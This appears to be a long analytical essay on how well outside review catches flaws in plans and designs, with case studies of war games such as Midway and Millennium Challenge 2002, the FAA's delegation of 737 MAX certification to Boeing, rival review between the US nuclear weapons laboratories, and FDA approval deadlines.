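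In the usual account of the game, the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* sank, but it was afloat again in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other Japanese carriers.

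The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives reasons to doubt this story. No records of the game survive. The account comes from Mitsuo Fuchida, an air commander who attended the game and co-wrote a 1951 book about the battle for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders. Historians have since found that Fuchida misdescribed other events, including how close the Japanese planes were to taking off when American dive bombers arrived. The museum calls him the only witness, but Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, notes that Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, was one of the umpires, though hardly an impartial source.

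Even if Fuchida's account is accurate, Ugaki may have been right to overrule the dice roll. In the real battle, high-altitude bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers without a hit, and dive bombers did the damage. Some retellings make the game seem to predict the battle more closely. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* states that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their commander later did, and that the umpire ruled it impossible.

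Another exchange, at the end of the game, was probably more important. Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them while their planes were away attacking Midway. A staff officer answered with a motto that roughly means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied, and gave a spoken order that the carrier force hold back half of its level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case of an ambush. Hanson writes that the force did not follow this order in the battle, and that historians have suggested this may have contributed more than anything else to the defeat. If so, the game had drawn attention to the plan's worst weakness a month before the battle.

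The Japanese navy had heeded a war game a few months earlier. In February 1942, Ugaki favoured attacking the British in India. A four-day game gave poor results, and the idea soon faded. Players had worried about finding the Allied fleet and about air attack. Both worries applied equally to Midway, but by May the Midway plan had much stronger support. American bombers had raided Japan in April, and the army had dropped its objections. Hanson thinks Yamamoto wanted the Midway game to be a formality, which suggests that a war game is more likely to stop a plan if it is held before leaders have committed to the plan.

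### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

Britain's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which worked on how to protect Atlantic convoys from German U-boats, could test its ideas against real submarines. Parkin (2020), in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, describes how its staff used the floor as a giant board to play out an attack by a group of U-boats.

The games suggested that after an attack the U-boats dived and came up behind the convoy, away from its escorts. According to Sky History, Jean Laidlaw, a member of the unit, realised that an existing tactic called Buttercup worked only by luck, because escorts using it could not predict where the U-boats would be. Laidlaw named the new tactic Raspberry, as in blowing a raspberry at Hitler. It sent the escorts to the rear of the convoy to catch the U-boats as they surfaced.

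By the time of the battle around convoy ONS 5 in May 1943, the escorts had better radar as well as the unit's tactics, and one battle cannot separate the effects of the two. Sky History therefore goes too far in calling the battle a "complete vindication" of the tactics. Admiralty Trilogy's *WATU Tactics and Training* (2025) argues that Gilbert Roberts, who ran the unit, probably confused some events when he recounted them later, and describes him as essentially an amateur in anti-submarine warfare when he began. Even so, escort captains could try a tactic on one convoy and change it before the next, which is a better check than most war games get.

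### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command staged what was then the most expensive war game in American history to test new ideas about winning wars quickly with better information and technology. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) puts the cost at $250 million. According to the command's final report, the game took more than two years to prepare and involved over 13,500 service members. It lasted about three weeks and combined computer simulations with live troops.

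The scenario was set in 2007, in a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded a Red team of 90 people against a Blue team of 350. Blue opened with an ultimatum to surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. He launched missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, and was over in five or ten minutes.

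Control, the team running the game, then had to decide how much of this to accept. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), records that control counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged that Blue also lost major warships and amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that control had simply kept enough ships afloat for Blue to continue.

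General William Kernan, who led the Joint Forces Command, had the ships refloated because live troops were waiting to carry out a landing and their transport planes were available for only 36 hours. He told Zenko that he "didn't have a lot of choice."

Kernan also argued that the losses were partly caused by how the simulation was run. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he explained that real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast. The computer copied their positions, so the simulated fleet sat within sight of the shore when it would normally have been over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' automatic defences because they kept attacking commercial traffic.

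According to Van Riper's report, the staff found after the attack that the models had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles fired by aircraft. The naval expert removed every hit by those missiles and concluded that only one of the lost ships, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. But the recount did not account for the fleet's position, which the organisers could have tested only by running the attack again with the ships further out.

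Other errors helped Blue. According to Van Riper, Blue fired 117 ship-launched interceptors against Red's ballistic missiles, 67 more than the navy would have owned even if its first 50 had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's apparent success at missile defence.

After the restart, control restricted Red more and more. It ordered Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. It refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons, and it scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the forces to take. When Blue could not locate Red's commander, control gave Blue his position every day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper had stopped commanding Red six days into the exercise.

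In September Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But in its own 752-page report, which did not become public for years, the command acknowledged that control had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" (quoted by Zenko). Van Riper's complaints became public in 2002, when someone leaked one of his e-mails to the *Army Times*, but his written report stayed secret much longer. According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

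Part of the dispute was about what kind of event this was. An article in War on the Rocks blames the command for mixing a war game, an experiment and a live exercise, which it says breaks the first rule of design. If the aim was to practise a landing with real troops, the restart was reasonable. But what happened after the restrictions began is very weak evidence that the new ideas would defeat a determined enemy.

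The official verdict on the concepts was less favourable than critics might have expected. Kernan recommended only two of the four main ones for further approval and said the other two were not ready. The Blue commander, B. B. Bell, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". He later set up at least 20 teams to look for weaknesses in American plans.

### One game or many

Suppose a plan would fail in one out of every five plays. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent plays is

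$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

One game has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, three games have about a 49% chance, and 24 have more than a 99% chance. But repeating the game helps only if the game can produce the failure. If the rules leave out the relevant weapon, or no Red player thinks of the right attack, even a hundred games will miss it.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Its report, *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), found that the invasion failed in most runs, though the United States usually lost many ships and aircraft. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone. The designers varied the assumptions from run to run, so we should not treat the share of Chinese defeats as the probability that a real invasion would fail. Comparing the runs is more useful for showing which assumptions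 affect the outcome, such as whether the United States fights and whether it can use bases in Japan.

AI language models could make war games much cheaper to repeat, since they can play the same scenario thousands of times. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with teams drawn from 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a whole team, the simulated players agreed with each other too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their actions.

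Those models are now well out of date, and current ones may play much better. But better play would not necessarily solve the problem suggested by the last result. If a model makes much the same choices whoever it is playing, a reviewer may learn little more from a thousand games than from one. A real enemy might also choose something the model never would.

### Do war games work?

Nobody seems to have good figures on how often war games find the flaws that matter. The Pentagon began a push for more and better games in 2015, and about five years later an article in War on the Rocks concluded that nobody yet knew whether they were working. This is hard to find out because many plans are never used in a war, and when one is, commanders may have already changed it because of the game.

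Poor record-keeping makes this worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's war games in *Defense Analysis* (2023). It found that different parts of the Pentagon stored their results in systems that did not share data. None of the five military services it examined had standard training or qualifications for the people who run games. The Pentagon had also not assessed the risks of relying on outside companies and research centres to provide war games. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's ten recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

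Sponsors can also influence the results. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues that bad data and institutional bias affect many games. The paper was making the case for a new centre, but Rubel had made a similar complaint in 2006, writing that organisations have little incentive to criticise games in which they have invested heavily, and that amateurs and even con artists can produce expensive games that look successful but mean nothing. Honest players may disagree too. Becca Wasser, who ran CNAS's gaming lab, told the journalist Chris Gordon that people can draw different lessons from the same game.

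Practitioners reply that critics are wrong to expect predictions from war games. Rubel calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that a game can show what might happen and why, but not what will happen. Some findings hardly depend on the fighting being realistic. In one game about a domestic disaster, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than wait for it to arrive. In another game, planners discovered that none of the services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

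This reply is reasonable, but it limits how a reviewer can use a game to approve a plan. When Red wins, the reviewer can examine how it won and ask whether the same thing could happen in a real war. Sometimes it could not, as may have been the case with the bombers in the Midway game, and rejecting the plan because of that loss alone would risk rejecting a sound plan. The reviewer learns less from a Blue win, which shows only that these Red players, under these rules, did not find a way to beat the plan.

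A game can be quick if the staff already have rules and know how to use them. The Japanese navy played its India and Midway games in about four days each. Large games take much longer to prepare than to play, and the analysis adds time. A month after Millennium Challenge ended, about 200 people were still working through the data, and Kernan said they were overwhelmed.

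## Who does the checking: the applicant's own engineers or a rival team

Reviewing an aircraft or warhead design, like playing Red against Blue's plan in a war game, takes people who understand the design well enough to find its flaws and are free to try. But most people who understand it that well work for the organisation that made it. The US government has tried two ways to deal with this shortage. In aviation, it uses delegated review, in which the proposer's own staff carry out checks on the reviewer's behalf. For nuclear weapons, it pays for two laboratories with similar skills and has each check the other's work.

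### How Boeing's engineers work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before US airlines can carry passengers in it. The law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified people outside government. In 2019, about 1,500 people at Boeing were in a unit that did this work. An engineer in the unit could determine, on the FAA's behalf, that part of a design met a safety rule, while still being paid by Boeing.

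The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Its staff also had to review the work the FAA had not delegated, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and its FAA members had not taken part in certifying the 737 MAX.

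Most aviation regulators delegate checks to the companies they regulate, because those companies already employ specialists whom a regulator would struggle to hire. Flying became extremely safe under this system. The panel noted that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to that record, so it does not measure how well the delegated checks worked, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself. The panel concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays involved and supervises it properly.

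### How MCAS changed during the review

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, reviewers could concentrate on what was different. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s.

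MCAS used a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the angle became too steep, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed near a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to cover these conditions. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, called this a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". But Boeing did not update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion.

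The safety analysis classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. The analysts multiplied the chance of a fault by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions at the time. A fault probability of 1 in 10,000 was therefore low enough:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights and was not meant for this purpose. Also, the multiplication is justified only if the fault does little harm in other conditions. Both crashes that followed happened within minutes of take-off.

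Boeing also assumed that a pilot would notice a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

$$4 \times 0.27 = 1.08 \text{ degrees}$$

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. The figure seems to have come from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect and what to do about it. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem. If a pilot took ten seconds, the stabilizer could move 2.7 degrees at the same rate.

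### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA had heard of MCAS, but the information was scattered among many documents that went to separate groups. According to the panel, the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from those documents which signals the software used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

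The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. The description of MCAS was also removed from Boeing's draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on how to respond if the stabilizer moved by itself. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. MCAS, software that could move the stabilizer automatically, had activated on both flights. In its later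 review of the design, the FAA (2021) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor and its tendency to reset and repeat its commands as safety issues.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, attributes the aircraft's two crashes to Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since a model could comply with them and still have two crashes within five months.

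It is less clear whether the FAA would have caught the problem without delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Fully informed engineers would have seen that MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way and probably have asked for a separate analysis. The panel thought this analysis would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

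That is plausible, but the panel already knew which system to examine. The FAA's engineers, some of whom had little experience, would have had to pick it out from a very large number of long documents. They might also have accepted the four-second assumption, since it matched their agency's guidance.

### Delegation since the crashes

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The act also requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do delegated work, and forbids their supervisors from interfering with that work. The disclosure requirement addresses the MCAS failure most directly, though it still depends on the company recognising that a system is critical.

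The FAA took back another delegated job, the final check that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it cited production quality problems. In September 2025 it returned part of the job to Boeing, whose inspectors began alternating weeks with the FAA's. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do all of these checks again because the two groups were reaching similar findings, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The agency said its inspectors would spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

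Alternating weekly between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's is a sensible way to test a delegated reviewer, and few institutions seem to try anything like it. But the two groups inspected different aircraft, so similar results do not show that they would have agreed about the same one. Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA was watching for differences. The trial could not have revealed another MCAS, because an aircraft with a dangerous design can pass its final check if Boeing has built it as the FAA approved.

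### Los Alamos and Livermore

The laboratory at Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with it, partly because Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that a second laboratory would reduce the risk of groupthink. Livermore deliberately tried different designs. The first few failed when tested, but by 1955 its designs were starting to work.

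Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work less often, because a nuclear test could usually show whether a design worked. But in one case, after Livermore had begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible.

The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, after more than a thousand. The laboratories can still test parts of a warhead, but they have to use simulations to predict how the whole nuclear package will behave. Each laboratory uses its own computer codes and its own equations for how plutonium responds to pressure. If the two simulations agree, both laboratories trust the result more. If they disagree, the scientists look for the reason, which is how they resolved some long-standing differences over plutonium.

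Under a regular procedure in place since 2008, the director of each laboratory asks for a team from the other to assess the weapons for which the director is responsible. The team builds its own model of the weapon, runs its own simulations and reports directly to the director who requested it. That director considers the report and a response from the laboratory's own designers before writing the annual letter on the state of the stockpile.

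The stakes are low, since no funding depends on the result. Former directors told the National Academies committee that this was one reason the procedure worked. The competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead had gone much worse. Each team had to criticise the other's design in front of officials from the Defense Department and the agency that funds both laboratories. The criticism improved both designs but left deep resentment, and Congress then cancelled the warhead. The committee recommended that rivals first answer criticism among themselves. This would probably make people more willing to admit mistakes, though the officials would see less of the disagreement.

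Rival reviews also take a lot of staff time. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined a single warhead, the W76. The laboratories later replaced these double reviews with smaller ones that seemed less cumbersome. By 2015, each laboratory took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them purely internal.

The National Academies found the peer review "healthy and robust", although Los Alamos and Livermore mostly lacked written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to include and what to do with the findings. The committee supported its verdict with examples of errors that reviewers had caught, many of them supplied by the laboratories. It could not say how many errors reviewers had missed. It noted that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems in its examples. A test shows whether a particular warhead works that day, but gives little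 evidence of how the same design will work after decades in storage.

### How long does plutonium last?

The explosion of a US nuclear weapon starts in its pit, a plutonium core. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium. The United States lost the ability to make pits in large numbers in 1989, so it needs to know how long the existing ones will last. According to the Arms Control Association, estimates of a pit's lifetime once ranged from 45 to 60 years.

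The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds the laboratories, asked them for new estimates by September 2006. Congress wanted an outside review, and the job went to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government and can see classified research. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) describes briefings from July 2004 to June 2006. JASON's members examined the laboratories' analysis of old nuclear tests, their simulations, and their experiments on aged plutonium, but did not try to reproduce the estimates. In some of the experiments, the laboratories had sped up the ageing by adding a form of plutonium that decays faster.

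The laboratories calculated a pit's lifetime from two quantities. The margin, $M$, is how far the weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, $U$, is how far that estimate might be wrong. A pit reaches the end of its life when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. In the simplest case, the margin starts at $M_0$ and falls by $S$ each year, while the uncertainty stays at $U_0$. The lifetime is then

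$$T = \frac{M_0 - U_0}{S}$$

Suppose the margin starts at 10 units and falls by 0.05 a year. The pit lasts 100 years if the uncertainty is 5, but only 40 if it is 8. Two teams could therefore agree on how fast plutonium ages and still get very different lifetimes. Hemley and colleagues warned about this for weapons with small margins, and asked for more peer review of those estimates within weeks.

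The scientists judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. For the other types, the laboratories had proposed or begun measures to compensate. But the scientists wrote that much work remained to determine how strong aged plutonium is under the extreme conditions of an explosion.

Opponents of a new pit factory have cited the study ever since. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thought the study had done harm. In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018), he complained that research on ageing had declined dramatically afterwards. He also said that scientists at the two laboratories had disagreed but were pressed to reach a consensus for JASON to review, which left important questions unresolved. If he is right, JASON may have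 missed some of the disagreement that a second laboratory is supposed to provide, though it had been hearing from both laboratories for two years and may have learned of the disagreement anyway.

Terry Wallace, who directed Los Alamos in 2018, also disagreed with JASON's findings. His laboratory was due to make some of the new pits, so it had an interest in the answer.

JASON returned to the subject in a short 2019 letter, which the NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON found no impending problem, but wrote that research on ageing had not received enough priority and that the computer codes might not be valid for old pits. It urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that the letter was part of the government's justification for its production plans.

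The public summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) states that some effects of ageing have appeared since 2010, but that the changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. JASON still wanted the government to be able to make new pits in case a problem emerged. Both sides of the argument over the factory can therefore quote JASON accurately. The group had mostly reviewed how plutonium ages, while the government also had to decide how much to spend to protect against being wrong. The NNSA has withheld the full 2026 report, so outsiders cannot follow the reasoning behind either conclusion.

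### What makes a check independent

A reviewer who works from the proposer's data inherits any mistakes in it. The FAA depended on what Boeing chose to send, and JASON depended on the laboratories' measurements. Even Los Alamos and Livermore rely on the same archive of old nuclear tests, which they can't add to. If a past measurement was wrong, both labs could adjust their codes to match it and then agree with each other.

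Separate models help expose mistakes in reasoning as long as they stay separate. The National Academies reported concern that they were becoming less so, because staff were moving between the laboratories and the government was encouraging the laboratories to share codes. Sharing saves money and spreads good methods, but it also makes the two laboratories more likely to get the same wrong answer. People who expect the teams to be independent may then trust that answer too much.

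Paying reviewers separately from the applicant matters because people find it hard to threaten their employer's plans. Boeing paid the engineers who made findings for the FAA, and CERN employed most of the panel that reviewed its collider. Livermore's reviewers do not work for Los Alamos, but the NNSA funds both laboratories and also paid for JASON's reviews. Livermore, Los Alamos and JASON have little to gain from protecting one another's mistakes, but all three may be slower to question something the whole weapons programme depends on.

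Reviewers also have to be free to object, and someone with the power to act has to hear them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, and the FAA had already found the same problem in interviews. Engineers with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. They could speak to the FAA directly on some technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Shanlai Lu, the NRC engineer who refused to support parts of the NuScale review, could at least put his objection on a public record. At the weapons laboratories, a reviewer's report goes directly to the other laboratory's director. Even then, the Air Force or Navy has sometimes decided not to fix a problem the reviewers found, perhaps because of the cost.

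A review can meet all of these conditions and still fail if both teams share the same mistaken beliefs. A rival laboratory in 1954 might also have treated lithium-7 as inert, as the designers of Castle Bravo did, because that was what weapons physicists believed. Some of the National Academies' best examples of peer review involve people from outside this group. At Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety system that several in-house reviews had missed. A nuclear fuel specialist with no weapons experience suggested a way to study ageing plutonium that both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted.

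An outsider needs relevant expertise to be useful. The fuel specialist already knew a lot about what radiation does to metal, which the weapons scientists were trying to work out. For MCAS, a second team of flight-control engineers might have accepted the four-second assumption as readily as the first. A psychologist who studied how pilots react to unexpected alarms would have been more likely to question it, but the FAA had very few such experts on its certification staff.

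## Whether more review time catches more errors

A reviewer with the right skills and the freedom to object can still run out of time. The reactor and aircraft cases don't show how much review time matters, because nobody reviewed the same design twice at different speeds. Drug approval offers better evidence, since regulators have approved hundreds of drugs under deadlines and doctors later report the harm those drugs do. Scientific journals have gone further by sending reviewers papers with deliberate mistakes, so the editors knew exactly which errors there were to find.

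### What the FDA can check

A company usually spends five to ten years testing a drug on thousands of people before asking the FDA to approve it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) report in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that an application can run to 100,000 pages or more. The application describes the drug's chemistry, its effects on the body, how the company will make it, and the results of every trial.

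The FDA cannot repeat the trials, but companies also submit individual patient records, which the agency's statisticians use to rerun the main analyses. For example, they can check whether a drug still appears to work when they count dropouts differently. Like the NRC's confirmatory analyses, this can expose a wrong calculation or a flattering choice of method. But the FDA's analysis will also miss any side effect that the trial's doctors never recorded.

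Reviewers also decide the dose, which patients should take the drug, and what the label should warn about. A rushed reviewer might therefore approve a good drug at an unsafe dose, or omit a warning that it is dangerous to take with another drug.

### The 1992 deadlines

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The target was six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing treatments. The target for other drugs was 12 months, later shortened to 10.

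The FDA had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. Once it had missed a deadline, it had much less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the target. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline changed from 12 months to 10.

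The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Both averages exceed the deadlines Congress set, presumably because the FDA often sends an application back to the company for more work.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of drugs approved since the law took effect. Of the drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. The rate was 3% for drugs approved at other times.

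The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The study had put only 28% of its drugs in that group, so the two sides seem to have disagreed even about which drugs belonged in it.

Carpenter released his data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA itself had "missed a whole bunch." KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives the corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

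Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few drugs, a handful of missed warnings made a large difference, and the correction reduced the ratio between the groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each one treated, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, and the company's experience. Drugs approved within two months of a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that the problems arose at the very end of a review, when staff should have been settling the label and the risk-management plans.

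In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also defended the FDA in the 2008 dispute, so both sides had a position to protect.

### Hard cases take longer

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers finish the easy ones early, the drugs left near the deadline will be riskier no matter how carefully reviewers examine them.

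*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a *JAMA* study of 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, gives some support to this. Safety problems emerged after approval for 32% of the products. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such problems, which is consistent with Carpenter's findings. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if shorter reviews simply missed more errors. The FDA probably reviewed these products quickly because the evidence was clear.

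The same study found 2.2 times the rate of problems among products with accelerated approval. Despite its name, this route mainly changes the evidence the FDA will accept. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that more than 80% of these approvals are for cancer drugs. A company can, for example, show that a tumour shrinks before it has shown that patients live longer. Reviewers could not have learned how long the patients would live by spending another six months on the same file.

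Cohen and colleagues partly avoided the problem of hard cases by looking at when drugs were approved. No law requires the FDA to approve more drugs in December, but that month accounted for 15% of its approvals and 21% of those in the other places they studied, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year. The economists think officials were trying to finish pending work.

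Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. They were no more novel than the others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for the December rush. The effect was larger in years when December was especially busy. The American estimate is barely statistically significant once the economists control for disease and year, though the European estimate is more certain.

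They also estimated the cost in lives. An average of 77 drugs won approval each December in the United States and the European Union, and a typical drug had about 1,200 adverse reports, of which 7.6% were deaths:

$$77 \times 1{,}200 \times 0.2 \times 0.076 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ deaths a year}$$

This is the low estimate, and the high one is 9,000. I would not rely on either, because the calculation assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths and that a less rushed review would have prevented the extra deaths.

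### What more time could not have found

Many side effects are too rare to appear in a trial. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no case at all is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{3{,}000} \approx 0.74$$

or 74%. A reviewer could study that trial for years and find nothing. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for signs in the FDA's reviews that a drug would later run into serious trouble. Priority drugs and drugs that already carried a boxed warning were more likely to. Other facts that were easy to quantify generally did not help, and they concluded that reviewers might have been unable to foresee these problems from the data they had.

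The 1992 law is a test of faster review. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after it and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings, although reviews had become much shorter. But the staff of the FDA's drug centre had also grown, from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The length of a review is a poor measure of the work involved, because a larger team can do the same work in less time.

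Together, these studies make me fairly confident that rushing at the end of a review does some harm, but much less confident about how much. They give little reason to think that adding months to every review would prevent many safety problems.

### The cost of waiting

Longer reviews can also lead to deaths by delaying useful drugs. If a sound drug would save 1,200 lives a year, each month of delay would lead to 100 deaths. If a dangerous drug would kill 2,000 people before the FDA withdrew it, an extra month of review would have to lower the chance of approving such a drug by about five percentage points to be worthwhile. The first month of a review might easily do that, but the thirtieth probably would not.

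The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, adds that strict standards discourage companies from developing new drugs. Those losses are even harder to count than the lives lost to delay. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, a rushed approval might do more good than harm. But they see no sense in relaxing the standard only before holidays, and suggest that regulators hold December's approvals and review them again in January.

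### Reviews in one or two months

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, started a programme that aimed to review some drugs in one to two months. A company whose drug served one of five national priorities could receive a voucher, which gave it more contact with FDA staff and let it submit its application in parts. A council of experts from several disciplines then reviewed the drug. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

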